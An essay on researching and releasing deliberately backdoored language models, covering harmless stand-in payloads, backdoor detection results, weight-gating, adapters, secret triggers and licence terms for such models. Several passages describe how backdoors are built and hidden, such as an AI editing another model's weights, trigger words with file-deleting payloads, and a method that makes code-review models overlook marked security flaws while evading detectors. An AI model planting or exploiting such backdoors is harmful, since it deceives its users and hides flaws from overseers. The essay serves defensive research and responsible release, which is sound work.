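Researchers who want to use a harmful payload can object that a harmless one is a poor substitute because it more easily survives safety training. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that turns off refusals but not one that makes the model switch to French. A study that finds a language switch survives safety training therefore shows little about whether a more dangerous payload would.

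*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traces how the French trigger passes through a Gaperon model, and warns that harmful payloads, single-token triggers and backdoors added in fine-tuning may not work the same way.

Even two harmless payloads can give different results. Antoun and colleagues searched the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model for features (patterns of internal activity) linked to the triggers. In one set of experiments, the best features for identifying the French and German triggers both scored 0.946 out of 1. When the researchers artificially activated features in prompts without a trigger, the model switched to French in up to 95% of cases but to German in at most 7%. They think the German result was weaker because German made up less than 1% of the training text. A researcher who studied only the French payload would have overestimated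 how easily such features can control a backdoor.

*SpecGuard* (2026) provides a more direct test, because it keeps the trigger the same and changes only the payload. Its detector uses a small clean model to predict the suspect model's next tokens and looks for a drop in how often the two agree. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detector scored between 0.927 and 0.980 on a phishing message, bad security advice and code that silently switched off a security check. It did much worse on a payload that steered conversations about technology towards a particular brand, because those answers looked like normal ones.

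The brand promotion was arguably the least harmful of the four, and it was the hardest to detect. How well this kind of detector works depends on how much the payload differs from a normal answer. A researcher can often reproduce that difference without the harm. For example, instead of adding code that switches off a security check, a model could add a setting that has no effect, in the same position and of about the same length.

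*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* argues that a harmless stand-in can be a harder test for auditors than a harmful backdoor. An auditor looking for the mechanism that links the trigger to compliance does not need to see a dangerous answer. A harmful backdoor might even be easier to find, because it would involve the internal features that safety training has created for refusals, and researchers already know something about those. The argument is plausible for this kind of detection, but the paper does not report a comparison with a harmful version.

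Antoun and colleagues expect other backdoors to have the same general structure, with some features detecting the trigger, others carrying the signal and others tracking the output. They expect the details to vary, particularly if the payload uses abilities that safety training normally suppresses.

The evidence so far supports using harmless payloads to study triggers and the link between trigger and behaviour. The evidence is weaker for studies of safety training, or of detectors that analyse the model's answers. In those cases, a team can train a few models with the harmful payload, keep them private, and run the same tests on them and on the harmless models. If the results agree, the team can publish the harmless weights along with the comparison. If they differ, the harmless models are a poor substitute, and other researchers will need to know that.

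### Two designs for the same question

Suppose a team wants to know whether a backdoor that makes an agent run a command will survive a customer's fine-tuning, and wants other groups to test their own fine-tuning methods on the same weights. It could build either of these models:

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A file path containing a real company's name | A file path containing "violet-harbour" |
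| Payload | Download and run a script from the team's own domain | The same command, with an address ending in ".invalid" |
| Accidental activations per day at the invented company with 2,000 requests, 0.5% of them containing the real name | About 5, at 50.9% per attempt | Almost none |
| Effect of one activation, if the agent may run commands | The machine runs whatever is at the address that day | The machine reports that it can't find the address |
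| Effect if the team stops paying for its domain | A stranger can choose what the machines run | None |

With either design, the team can count how often the planted command appears before and after fine-tuning. The figure of five a day assumes that Design A matches the success rate of the largest models in the agentic backdoors study. Design B's success rate could be higher or lower, so the team would have to measure it.

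Design B is the better choice for this question. An attacker who found the model in a company's product could trigger the backdoor at will but would gain only an error message and the knowledge that the company was using the model.

Design A would be justified only if the team's question depended on the real name, for example whether a model's existing knowledge of a company makes the backdoor harder to remove. Even then, the team could keep the name and replace the address, because the live server adds nothing to either study.

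## Choosing what to publish and who may download it

A team that has built a relatively safe model, such as Design B, still has to decide how much of it to share. The main options, from least to most open, are:

| What the team releases | What other researchers can do |
|---|---|
| A paper only | Read about the backdoor and try to rebuild it from the description |
| The recipe (training data and scripts) | Train a similar model |
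| Remote access | Send prompts to the team's own copy, and perhaps read its activations |
| An adapter | Add the backdoor to their own copy of the base model |
| Gated weights | Download the model after accepting terms or getting approval |
| Open weights with a secret trigger | Download the model and search for the trigger |
| Everything | Repeat every test in the paper |

The risks don't rise steadily down this table. An attacker can turn an adapter into the full model in minutes, but ordinary users are much less likely to run an adapter by mistake than a full model. Keeping the trigger secret hinders attackers but doesn't protect someone who activates the backdoor by accident.

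### What five papers released

Papers about backdoors often state which files the researchers will share. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) trained models from scratch on poisoned text to see which planted behaviours would survive later training. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a way to remove backdoors by merging a compromised model with a clean one, and built its test models with eight existing attacks.

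Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, developed a backdoor for models that write by filling in masked words over many passes instead of from left to right. One trigger was the ordinary word "smirked", and its payload was a command that deletes the user's files. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, gave an inexpensive AI model the tools to edit another model's weights and told it to plant a backdoor. The edited models classified positive reviews as negative when the symbol § appeared alone at the end of the prompt.

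Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, trained models to ignore any passage between two marks, which can be as ordinary as comment tags. The models leave the passage out of summaries and deny that it exists. One version, trained for code review, overlooks security flaws between the marks, so an attacker could hide a flaw from any project that used the model to check new code.

| Paper | Released | Withheld or restricted | Reason given |
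|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Code and 105 checkpoints (both planned) | Possibly the poisoned data, which the code can recreate exactly | Openness makes the work reproducible |
| Chen and colleagues | The defence, and scripts for the attacks | Backdoored weights and exact triggers | Publishing them could enable misuse |
| Cao and colleagues | A link to a public codebase | Checkpoints, poisoned data and automated attack pipelines | These would directly enable misuse |
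| Russinovich | Recipe, detectors and data generators | Backdoored checkpoints, for research only, with approval of each request | Anyone could use the checkpoints directly |
| Liu and colleagues | Experimental protocol and overall results | Modified checkpoints, raw prompts and weight updates, with no unrestricted release | Full release would make attacks easier |

The first row records an intention from 2024, and a plan in a paper does not guarantee that the files appeared.

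These decisions have little to do with how dangerous the weights are. The models that Liu and colleagues withheld are among the safest in the table, since few attackers could profit from a misclassified film review. Russinovich's models could help hide a security flaw in real software, yet researchers can request them. A command that deletes files is benign only if no software runs it, although Cao and colleagues describe their triggers and payloads as benign. Anyone using that model to edit a short story could type the trigger word "smirked" by chance, so there would be good reason to withhold it even if no attackers existed.

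The 105 checkpoints have the strongest case for release. They cover five model sizes, seven poisoning settings and three stages of training. Few groups could repeat the 35 pretraining runs that produced them, each on 100 billion tokens. The models also saw only about 5% of the data that a full training run would use, so they would be a poor choice for a product.

Withholding weights can also hinder researchers even when the models are cheap to make. Liu and colleagues' AI editor changed a whole matrix of weights in 17 of its 18 runs. In the other run, it rewired a single neuron, changing 6,144 of the model's 1.24 billion weights. A researcher who wanted to study that edit could repeat the experiment several times without getting another like it, though they could afford to keep trying at an average of $1.74 a run.

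### Anthropic's sleeper agents

Anthropic did not publish the weights of its original sleeper agents, but it did publish instructions, prompts and training data. The guide, *How to train your own sleeper agents*, says that repeating the work on other companies' models would be valuable, and that Anthropic was unlikely to do so. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, the paper's first author pointed listeners to the guide and said he would be excited to see others extend the work.

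The guide does not explain why it leaves out the weights. The most likely reason is that publishing them would have given away a version of Claude. This fits what happened later, when Sheshadri and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's bias-exploiting model on Llama and released the result, which Anthropic announced on its own research blog. The company evidently had no general objection to publishing deliberately flawed models, though it might still have objected to publishing one that writes exploitable code, which is a more dangerous flaw.

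Outsiders who followed the guide had to make several choices themselves. The guide supplies the code examples but not the ordinary helpful conversations that the training also needs. It recommends starting from a model without harmlessness training, but says that a jailbroken assistant or a raw pretrained model might work. The main data file paired some prompts with the wrong answers until readers noticed and the team corrected it. Anyone who trained on the file before the correction would have built a different model from the one in the paper, possibly without realising it. In March 2026, a blog post also called *Sleeper Agents* (2026) was still trying to reproduce the results.

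### Publishing the recipe but not the weights

Publishing the method for making a dangerous model but withholding the model itself can seem inconsistent, and withholding it does very little to stop a capable attacker. Liu and colleagues' runs took an average of 16.5 minutes each on one consumer GPU. With the trigger present and one attempt per review, the edited models misjudged 99.2% of positive reviews. These models had at most 3 billion parameters, but AISLE's cheap backdoors worked in much larger ones. Cao and colleagues trained their smaller models on two workstation GPUs.

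Withholding the weights does much more to prevent accidents. Nobody would deploy a training script as a chatbot by mistake, and no inference provider can add a script to its catalogue. Whoever runs the script knows that the resulting model has a backdoor. The papers in the table mostly justify their restrictions as protection against misuse, but protection against accidental deployment would be a better argument.

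As a precaution, Chen and colleagues wrote scripts that contain no harmful payloads and generate triggers from random seeds, so each team that runs them can get a different trigger. If one of the resulting models ended up in a product, an attacker could not activate its backdoor with a string from the paper. But two teams can't directly compare their detectors unless they agree on a seed. Zhang and colleagues instead designed their code so that everyone who runs it gets identical poisoned data.

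A more serious objection is that people who follow a recipe may publish the models they make. Some of the sleeper agents that outsiders put on Hugging Face carry much weaker warnings than Anthropic would probably have written. A well-documented official copy might have reduced demand for unofficial ones, although some researchers would have wanted their own versions anyway. A team that releases only a recipe should include a model card with warnings that others can attach to the models they build.

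Russinovich gives a different reason for publishing the recipe but restricting the weights. He argues that openness helps defenders more than attackers, because the attack needs only "a fine-tuning API and one idea", while the details of good auditing are easier to get wrong.

This is convincing for the simplest version of his attack. An attacker deletes the marked passage from a document, collects the original model's answers about what remains, and fine-tunes the model to give those answers when it sees the whole document. But this version leaves traces. In one model, a simple classifier identified the hidden content from the internal activations 57% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

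The stronger version takes more work. It uses a second copy of the model as a teacher and blocks all information from flowing out of the marked passage in that copy. The student learns to match the teacher's probabilities, and the training penalises it for paying attention to the passage. This cut the classifier's accuracy to 2.7%, and an attacker might not have thought of it. However, the student pays abnormally little attention to the passage, which is a different trace that the published detectors can find. The student scored 0.42 on a measure where the original model scored 1.97. Publishing the stronger recipe along with these detectors therefore gives defenders some help, but the detectors work well only if the investigator already knows or suspects what the marks are.

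Restricting the weights also matters more for Russinovich's larger models. The stronger method updates all of a model's weights, and he applied it to models with 4 billion to 120 billion parameters. Many people could afford to repeat it on the smallest, but the largest would take far more computing power. An attacker with a modest budget would therefore gain most from downloading the largest checkpoint, which other researchers would also find hardest to rebuild.

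### Remote access

A publisher who runs the model on its own server can limit its use, record what people do with it and switch it off. But the publisher has to pay for the server, and research that depends on it stops when the money runs out.

The service has to return whatever researchers need for the planned work. Prompts and activations were not enough for the entrant who solved Jane Street's first large model from its weights. Someone who didn't know the marks could hardly find one of Russinovich's backdoors through ordinary chat, because the models behave normally on documents without them.

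If the service also returned the probabilities of possible next tokens, an investigator who knew the marks could replace the words between them and measure the effect on these probabilities. The probabilities changed 14 to 23 times less in the models with the stronger backdoor than in the originals. This test requires the clean base model for comparison, so the publisher should offer both models through the same service.

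Returning probabilities also makes it easier for someone to train a student model that inherits the backdoor. A publisher can reduce this risk by limiting the number of requests, because testing the model takes far fewer requests than collecting a training set.

### How gated access works

On Hugging Face, anyone can read the card of a gated model, but only logged-in users with permission can download its files. A user who requests access shares their username and email address with the publisher. The publisher can also require the user to tick boxes and answer questions, for example about their employer and intended research.

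With automatic approval, users get access as soon as they submit the form. With manual approval, they wait for the publisher to accept or reject them. In both cases the publisher can download a list of the requests, with names, email addresses, dates and decisions. Approval covers only one account, so each member of a laboratory has to apply separately. The publisher can withdraw access later, but this only prevents new downloads.

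Automatic approval barely hinders an attacker, but it protects well against mistakes. The publisher can require everyone who downloads the model directly to tick a box next to a sentence such as "I understand that this model contains a deliberate backdoor". Software that collects public models in bulk also can't download the files without a token from an approved account. If the model's payload is harmless, the publisher may need no other control.

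Manual approval can keep out some attackers, but the publisher has little evidence for judging applicants. Anyone can open an account with a free email address and claim to study backdoors. A university address is better evidence of who an applicant is, but not of what they intend to do. In the release statement, Russinovich promises a decision on each request but gives no criteria.

Limiting the weights to established institutions would also exclude useful people, such as independent researchers like Khilar and the undergraduates who applied for computing grants in the SaTML contest. A publisher could instead ask applicants for a short research plan and a link to earlier work, which need not be academic.

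### How gates fail

A gate protects only one repository, and any approved user can upload an ungated copy elsewhere. If each approved user independently has a probability *p* of doing this, the chance that at least one of *n* users will do it is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

Suppose each approved user independently has a 1% chance of re-uploading the weights publicly, a figure invented for illustration. With 20 approved users, the chance of a public copy is about 18%. With 200, it is about 87%. Requiring approval can therefore keep weights within a small group for a while, but a popular research model will probably leak. The person who re-uploads it might only want to share a compressed version or save colleagues from filling in the form, without any malicious intent.

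Gated access can also fail because nobody answers requests, for example when the only person who can approve them is a doctoral student who has since graduated. New researchers who follow the rules then cannot get the model, while earlier users keep their copies and can pass them on. To avoid this, a team can put the repository under an organisation's account, make at least two people responsible for requests, and state on the model card how soon applicants should expect a reply. It can also decide in advance what will happen when nobody is left to answer. The team could switch a harmless model to automatic approval, and might transfer responsibility for a dangerous one to another institution or delete the files.

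### Releasing only an adapter

An adapter release contains only the changes that training made. The commonest type of adapter is called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. As Chen and colleagues explain, it leaves a weight matrix *W* unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, *B* and *A*. The model then uses:

**W + BA**

A matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns contains *dk* numbers, and an adapter of rank *r* contains *r*(*d* + *k*). If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 8, the adapter contains 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% of the roughly 16.8 million in *W*.

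Users have to load an adapter together with its base model, so they are unlikely to run a backdoored adapter without at least visiting its page. Catalogues that accept only full weights, such as Featherless's, will also exclude it. These protections last only until somebody merges the adapter into the base model and uploads the result.

Researchers lose little, because they can make the same merge before running their tests. The adapter may also help them, since it shows exactly what training changed. For the same reason, adapters are a bad choice for blind contests. An adapter would have given Jane Street's entrants the weight differences they had to work out for themselves.

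Some backdoors don't fit in an adapter. Cao and colleagues planted one in an 8-billion-parameter model using an adapter of rank 8, but Russinovich warns that his stronger method can fail if training may change only a limited set of weights. Some direct edits are even smaller than an adapter. Liu and colleagues' single-neuron edit would take up about 12 kilobytes at 16 bits per weight, plus a record of which weights to replace. They withheld their weight updates along with the full checkpoints, which makes sense if they were worried about attackers. If their main concern had been accidental deployment, they could have published the updates.

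### Keeping the trigger secret

A publisher can also release the full weights but keep the trigger secret, which allows blind tests and hinders attackers. In Russinovich's experiments, the trigger was a pair of marks, and someone who knew them could test a model by putting a made-up fact between them and asking about it. The original 120-billion-parameter model answered all eight such questions correctly, and the backdoored version answered none. Someone with the weights and a list of likely marks could also identify the trigger. When Russinovich screened 192 candidate pairs, the true pair ranked first for every suspect model. But an automated search that started without such a list never found the marks.

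The result is encouraging for a publisher who wants to keep a trigger secret, if the trigger is unusual enough to be on nobody's list. Even then, other strings may activate the same payload, as Hughes and colleagues found.

Secrecy also hurts companies that suspect they have deployed the model, because they can't test it by simply entering the trigger, and they can't block the trigger. A publisher should therefore keep only rare triggers secret and disclose any that could turn up in normal work.

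A backdoor's trigger is easy to leak. Chen and colleagues say they withhold their exact triggers, but their paper's appendix names "instantly" and "frankly" as the two words that together activated one of the backdoors. This does no harm because the team did not release the model. If the weights had been public, the same slip would have ruined a blind test. Before publishing, a team should search the paper, evaluation scripts, example outputs and code repository history for the trigger.

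Investigators also need a way to confirm a correct answer, even if the publisher loses its record of the trigger. The publisher can release a cryptographic hash of the trigger, a short code that anyone can calculate from the trigger but nobody can practically reverse. An investigator who thinks they have found the trigger can hash their answer and compare the result with the published hash.

Publishing a hash of the trigger works well only for long, random strings. An attacker could hash millions of common words and phrases and look for a match, so a hash of "smirked" would not keep the trigger secret. The investigator also needs the exact string, including spaces, and triggers are often inexact. Somebody who had found nearly all of Jane Street's pi trigger would have got the same negative result as somebody who was completely wrong. The publisher should therefore also offer to judge near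 misses and set a date for disclosing the trigger.

### Combining the options

The team behind Design B wants other groups to test whether their own fine-tuning removes the backdoor. Those groups need the same starting weights, so a recipe is not enough, and remote access would work only if the team ran everyone's training. The groups also need the trigger to check whether the payload still appears. Because the payload is harmless, the main concern is accidental deployment. The team could release an adapter, approve download requests automatically, and describe the trigger fully on the model card.

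In a contest for detecting unknown backdoors, entrants should get full weights, including some from clean models, but no recipe and no trigger until the contest ends. For a model that hides security flaws from code reviewers, manual approval of downloads is easier to justify, at least for versions that are expensive to rebuild. The team could still publish a small version for everyone else with a harmless payload, such as ignoring marked sentences about the weather.

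## Writing the licence and the research-only disclaimer

Whichever files a team releases, it also has to write the terms and warnings that go with them. Three kinds of text are easy to confuse:

- A **licence** gives other people permission to use, change and share the model, usually on conditions. It is the text meant to bind them.
- A **disclaimer of warranty** states that the publisher does not promise that the model works or is fit for any purpose. It is normally a paragraph inside the licence.
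- An **intended-use statement**, usually on the model card, tells readers what the model is for and what they should not do with it.

*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption for Responsible Licensing of AI* (McDuff, Korjakow et al., 2024) points out that model cards have no mechanism for enforcing how people use a model. A "not for production" notice on a model card is therefore only advice unless the licence repeats it.

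| | Careless user | Malicious user | Someone who receives a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Helps if the user's employer checks licences before adopting a model | Gives the publisher grounds for a lawsuit, if anyone can identify the user | May still apply, but the recipient may never see it |
| Disclaimer of warranty | Does not prevent an accident, but may protect the publisher afterwards | Has no effect on an attack | Often missing, because the licence text is missing |
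| Intended-use statement | Helps most, if the user reads it | Has no effect | Disappears unless somebody copies the card |

A disclaimer of warranty works less well for a deliberate defect than for an accidental one. Developers offer ordinary models "as is" because they can't know every fault, but the publisher of a sleeper agent knows about the backdoor. One widely used licence, described below, limits the publisher's liability except where the law requires otherwise, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of the exception. That limit may not protect a publisher who hid a backdoor from users. It may also do little against claims from customers of a company that uses the model, since they never accepted the licence.

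### Permissive licences beside a warning

Many backdoored models have permissive licences such as MIT or Apache 2.0, which let anyone use a model for any purpose, including a commercial one, if they keep certain notices. *Backdoored_Model*, a compromised version of Microsoft's Phi-2, has an MIT licence and a model card that warns against using it in deployed or production systems. Featherless' *mistral-7b-backdoored* (2026) describes a model for research and education, but the model's Apache 2.0 licence also allows commercial use.

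The maker permits a use and advises against it, which is not a legal contradiction. But a company that put either model into a product would not break the licence, and the maker could not use the licence to object when an inference provider listed the model.

A permissive licence and a research-only disclaimer contradict each other when a publisher puts both in the licence terms. Alamerton's *2-dec* lists a backdoored model's terms as "MIT License - For research purposes only". The MIT licence allows every purpose, so a user can't tell which part applies. A publisher who wants to restrict use needs a different licence, while one who is happy with MIT should move the phrase about research to the intended-use statement.

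Some publishers also try to shift the blame to users in advance. Zhou uploaded a malware demonstration, which used malicious code rather than backdoored weights, under an MIT licence. The card includes a statement that users should take full legal responsibility for any abuse. This may discourage a few people, but a publisher can't decide alone who is responsible to a victim who never saw the page.

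Permissive licences suit many backdoored models. Researchers need to fine-tune, merge and compress these models and share the results, and their institutions already know the standard terms. An attacker would ignore a stricter licence. If the payload is harmless, the publisher loses little by choosing Apache 2.0 and putting the warning in the model card.

Apache 2.0 also gives publishers a modest way to keep a warning attached to a model. If a release includes a file named NOTICE, anyone who distributes a derivative must pass on the attribution notices in it. The publisher can put the warning in that file, beside the names of the model and its makers. A distributor could argue that the warning is not an attribution notice and remove it, but copying the whole file is less work.

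### OpenRAIL-M and its list of banned uses

Licences with behavioural-use clauses are meant to forbid harmful uses while leaving a model open to everyone else. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million model repositories on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12.1% used this kind of licence, compared with 61.5% for conventional open-source licences.

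A common example is the BigScience Open RAIL-M License (BigScience, 2022), from the research collaboration behind the multilingual model BLOOM. It allows people to use, change and share a model, but bans 13 kinds of use, such as breaking the law, harassing people and giving medical advice. Anyone who shares the model must pass on these restrictions, include a copy of the licence and mark any files they changed.

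OpenRAIL-M covers more ways of passing on a model than MIT or Apache 2.0 do. It counts offering the model through a hosted service as distribution, so an inference provider has to tell its users about the restrictions. Under a permissive licence, a provider that never hands over a copy of the weights generally has no such duty. OpenRAIL-M also counts a student model as a derivative if it was trained on the original's outputs to perform similarly. This is useful for a backdoored model because students can inherit the backdoor.

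But the 13 bans do not mention backdoors, malware or production use. An attacker who used a published trigger to break into a company's system would probably violate the ban on unlawful use, but the company that had deployed the model by mistake would violate nothing unless its product did something else on the list. The standard terms therefore do not prohibit accidental deployment, which is the accident a publisher most needs to prevent.

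OpenRAIL-M also lets people share the model without the model card that carries the warning. They have to keep the copyright and attribution notices, but not the card. A related licence from BigCode, a project that builds open models for writing code, requires anyone who shares a model to keep all "Explanatory Documentation" and to document their own changes at least as well. If the publisher's card counts as part of that documentation, uploading a compressed copy without it would breach the licence. For a backdoored model, this clause may be more useful than the list of banned uses.

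OpenRAIL-M also requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. This term fits backdoored models badly because researchers who compare detectors all need the same version.

### Research-only licences

A "not for production" restriction is binding only if the publisher puts it in the licence. Some developers already do this with ordinary models. The weights of *llama-3_1-8b-tfree-hat-sft*, for example, come with the Open Aleph License, which allows non-commercial research and educational use. McDuff and colleagues ran an online tool that let people build a licence from 25 behavioural-use clauses, 10 of them compulsory. Users created 308 licences in 14 months, and they chose the research-only type most often.

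To prevent accidental deployment, it is better to forbid particular settings, such as any service whose users do not know about the backdoor, than to ban commercial use. A commercial ban would exclude a security company that wants to test its scanner, even though the publisher hopes to help such users. It might also allow a university to run the model as a help-desk chatbot, which would expose students to the backdoor.

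A publisher who writes such a clause will have a non-standard licence, which fewer people will understand. One of the four developers McDuff and colleagues interviewed in their earlier study had avoided modifying an existing licence because users would struggle to tell the versions apart. The researchers recommend standard clauses that publishers can combine, with custom wording only where a project needs it.

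An unusual licence doesn't keep a model out of a commercial catalogue either. Featherless' *Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-Backdoored* (2026) describes a model for academic research with the licence label "other". It also lists input and output prices and advertises tool calling. The label doesn't show whether the licence forbids commercial use, so this may not be a breach, but a customer would have to look elsewhere for the terms.

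### The Gaperon-Scope licence

A licence can also forbid people from using a release to build new backdoors. Antoun and colleagues published Gaperon-Scope, a set of tools that break down the internal activity of Gaperon models into separate features. Its licence, which users must accept, forbids using the tools or insights from them to train or deploy models with harmful hidden behaviours.

This wording addresses the likely misuse much more directly than OpenRAIL-M's general list, but it would be hard to apply to insights. Someone who only read the paper would not have accepted the licence, and copyright generally does not protect ideas. Even if a malicious model used the same internal mechanism, nobody could easily prove where its maker had learned about it.

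The clause may also restrict defenders. It allows harmless hidden behaviours but, read literally, would forbid using the tools to build a model with a harmful payload for comparison, even if the model stayed private. A publisher who borrows the clause could add an exception for defensive research on isolated machines.

The terms also need to be visible where people download the files. One of the repositories is *Gaperon Scope*, from ALMAnaCH, the Inria team that built Gaperon. An unofficial copy of its card from May 2026, four months before the paper, describes the tools as research artefacts but shows no licence terms. ALMAnaCH may have added them later, but anyone who had already downloaded the files might not have agreed to them.

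### Limits set by the base model

A publisher who starts from someone else's model can't give users more permission than that model's licence allows. McDuff and colleagues note that Llama and Gemma have behavioural-use terms, and that Llama also has terms about commercial use. They list Mistral, Granite, Qwen and Phi among the model families with conventional open-source licences. These licences give a publisher much more freedom, but models in the same family can have different licences.

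Backdoored Llama models carry inconsistent licence labels. Featherless' *trojan-llama-8b* (2026) shows a model that keeps the Llama 3.1 licence label, while Featherless' *llama2-7B-backdoor-DEPLOYMENT* (2024) shows one built on Llama 2 but labelled Apache 2.0. A company that relied on the Apache label could break Meta's terms without knowing that they applied.

The model card for *Sleeper-Agent*, a version of the first LLaMA triggered by any mention of mango pudding, is more careful. Its maker labelled the licence "other" because the original model had special terms, and directed readers to another repository for them. Including the text in the new repository would save readers from having to search for the terms if the other one disappeared.

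The base model's licence can also affect the choice of payload. A model that secretly writes exploitable code might breach a licence that forbids creating malware or deceiving people, even if its makers only want to study detection. A team should check the licence before training and, if the payload might breach it, either ask the developer for permission or choose another base model. In a post about its own licence, BigScience advises people whose harmless work falls under a restriction to ask the licensor for an exception.

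Releasing only an adapter may not avoid these conditions. OpenRAIL-M defines a derivative as any modification of the model or any work based on it, which probably includes an adapter. Users will also need the base model, which is covered by its own licence.

Leaving out the licence does not help either. The card for *Qwen Coder Insecure*, a model trained to write insecure code for a study of how narrow training can cause wider misbehaviour, has a one-line warning about production use but no licence information. Without a licence or other permission, copyright law may prevent others from copying or changing a model, so a cautious researcher might avoid it, but the missing licence would not stop an attacker.

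### Gaperon's card and licence

The Gaperon models have a harmless backdoor that their makers disclosed, but an ordinary user could easily miss the disclosure. ALMAnaCH's model card, *Gaperon-1125-8B*, presents the 8-billion-parameter model as the main release and the one "recommended" for general use at that size. Further down, it describes the model as primarily a research artefact. It lists production, safety-critical applications and commercial deployment without a research context as out of scope, along with any use by people who have not read the paper.

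The model card discloses the planted data in a short note near the end, after the evaluation results. The note states that the model contains three types of harmless data poisoning for safety research, but it does not describe the types or give the triggers or payloads. The card's limitations section does not mention the poisoning.

Someone comparing French-English models could reasonably take "general use" as a recommendation for ordinary work and stop reading before the warnings. The phrase may only mean that this model is the default choice among several Gaperon variants.

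The licence does not resolve the confusion. The card's metadata, which Hugging Face uses for its labels, specifies OpenRAIL-M. The card's text calls the licence "fully open", although it bans 13 kinds of use. None of those bans covers production in general, so a business that used Gaperon as a customer-service chatbot would go against the card without necessarily breaking the licence. OpenRAIL-M's introduction mentions that the model card informs the licence, and a lawyer might try to argue from that, but the binding restrictions are in a separate list that does not include the card's out-of-scope uses.

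ALMAnaCH disclosed deliberate flaws more prominently on other model cards. The limitations section of the card for the chat version, *Gaperon-1125-8B-SFT*, includes the poisoning. The card for *Gaperon-Garlic-1125-24B* has a warning near the top about a different deliberate flaw. About half of that model's training data came from benchmark test sets, because the team wanted to study how cheating on benchmarks affects a model.

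It is unclear whether users still have to accept conditions before downloading the 8-billion-parameter model. An unofficial copy of ALMAnaCH's page from February 2026 includes a request to accept conditions and share contact information, but another unofficial copy, from May, does not. Either the team had removed the request or the May copy failed to capture it. The live page would show whether the request is in place now. The February copy also lists 24 downloads in the previous month, two fine-tuned versions, one compressed version and no inference provider.

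The May copy also shows instructions for running and serving the model, placed above the card. A developer could copy the commands without scrolling down to the poisoning note. A publisher may not be able to move such instructions, but can put the warning in the card's first sentence. For Gaperon, that sentence could give the two Latin triggers, which are already public, and say that the makers planted them to make the model switch languages.

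### What happens to terms and cards downstream

Nobody appears to have measured how often warnings about deliberate backdoors survive when people copy or modify a model. Studies of models in general suggest that many of these warnings will disappear.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and compared fine-tuned models with their parents. Licences tended to change from restrictive or commercial to permissive, or to ones that require derivatives to stay open, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. Model cards became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text. Only 67% of the models had a card, and the median card had about 238 words. A warning in the middle of a long card could therefore easily disappear from a derivative's page.

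*From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li et al., 2025) searched GitHub for Python programs that loaded any of about 9,000 popular models, then compared each program's licence with the model's. In 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, the application had a permissive licence that dropped the model's restrictions. When the model had a machine-learning licence with use restrictions, only 0.4% of links led to an application in the same licence category.

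These figures probably overstate the number of legal breaches. A program can load a model by name from Hugging Face without including the weights, and its own code can have a different licence from the model's. But the figures show that someone who reads only the application's licence will rarely learn about the model's restrictions. A developer who built an application on a backdoored model could leave its users equally uninformed. The researchers estimate that choosing a compatible licence would resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in applications.

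Even models labelled with permissive licences often lack the licence text. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked 4,077 models labelled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause and found that 95.8% lacked the full text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. Among applications using models that had both, only 5.75% kept the notice. By contrast, 74.2% of applications on GitHub included both the text and a copyright notice for their own licences.

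A publisher who selects "MIT" from a menu but uploads no licence file has left the warranty disclaimer out of the repository, because the disclaimer is part of the licence text. This matters to anyone relying on the disclaimer. Adding the file takes a minute and gives other people the text to copy, though it doesn't ensure that they will.

Warnings about backdoors might survive better than ordinary licence terms because they are more striking. The Featherless listings suggest that automatic summaries can preserve them. But someone who uses a script to compress hundreds of models may never read their cards. Publishers should keep the warning short and put it first, so that it has the best chance of surviving if the card is shortened.

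### Whether anyone has enforced a behavioural-use clause

No publicly known court case appears to have enforced a behavioural-use clause against a user of an open-weight model. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models*, part of a guide to research practice, says ways of enforcing such licences are still being developed. Publishers may have complained privately, and nobody can count the people who read a licence and decided against a harmful use.

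Violations are hard to find. McDuff and colleagues describe the tools for tracking whether people follow these clauses as "severely lacking". A scanner may detect that a program uses a particular model, but it can't easily detect what people use the model for. Academic groups and small organisations, which publish many of the backdoored models, may have no way to find out how people use them.

A publisher who finds a violation has to decide whether to act. BigScience leaves enforcement to the licensor, but argues that the restrictions still deter people because enforcement is always possible. It also warns that the restrictions alone may not prevent misuse.

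It may also be unclear who can sue. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, a lawyer's reading of the licence, Mitchell (2023) notes that people who share a model must make the restrictions enforceable, but that the text doesn't make clear who may enforce them or whether anyone has to. Suppose a university publishes a backdoored model, a company shares a modified version, and someone uses that version to harm another person. Mitchell could not tell from the licence whether the university or the victim could sue the user, or whether the company would have to act.

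Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences, as Jewitt and colleagues point out, but they have not fully settled how copyright applies to model weights. If copyright doesn't protect a particular set of weights, the publisher may have to show that the user agreed to the terms as a contract. A gate that records each user's acceptance would be better evidence of that agreement than a licence file in a folder.

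Even when a lawsuit succeeds, Mitchell notes, lawyers cost money and the violator may have little to give beyond a promise to stop. Legal threats work best on people whom the publisher can identify and who have something to lose.

Unlike an anonymous attacker, inference providers and companies usually have a name, a reputation and perhaps a lawyer who reads licences. The clauses most worth writing are therefore those that address careless deployment by legitimate organisations, although most behavioural-use clauses target deliberate harm.

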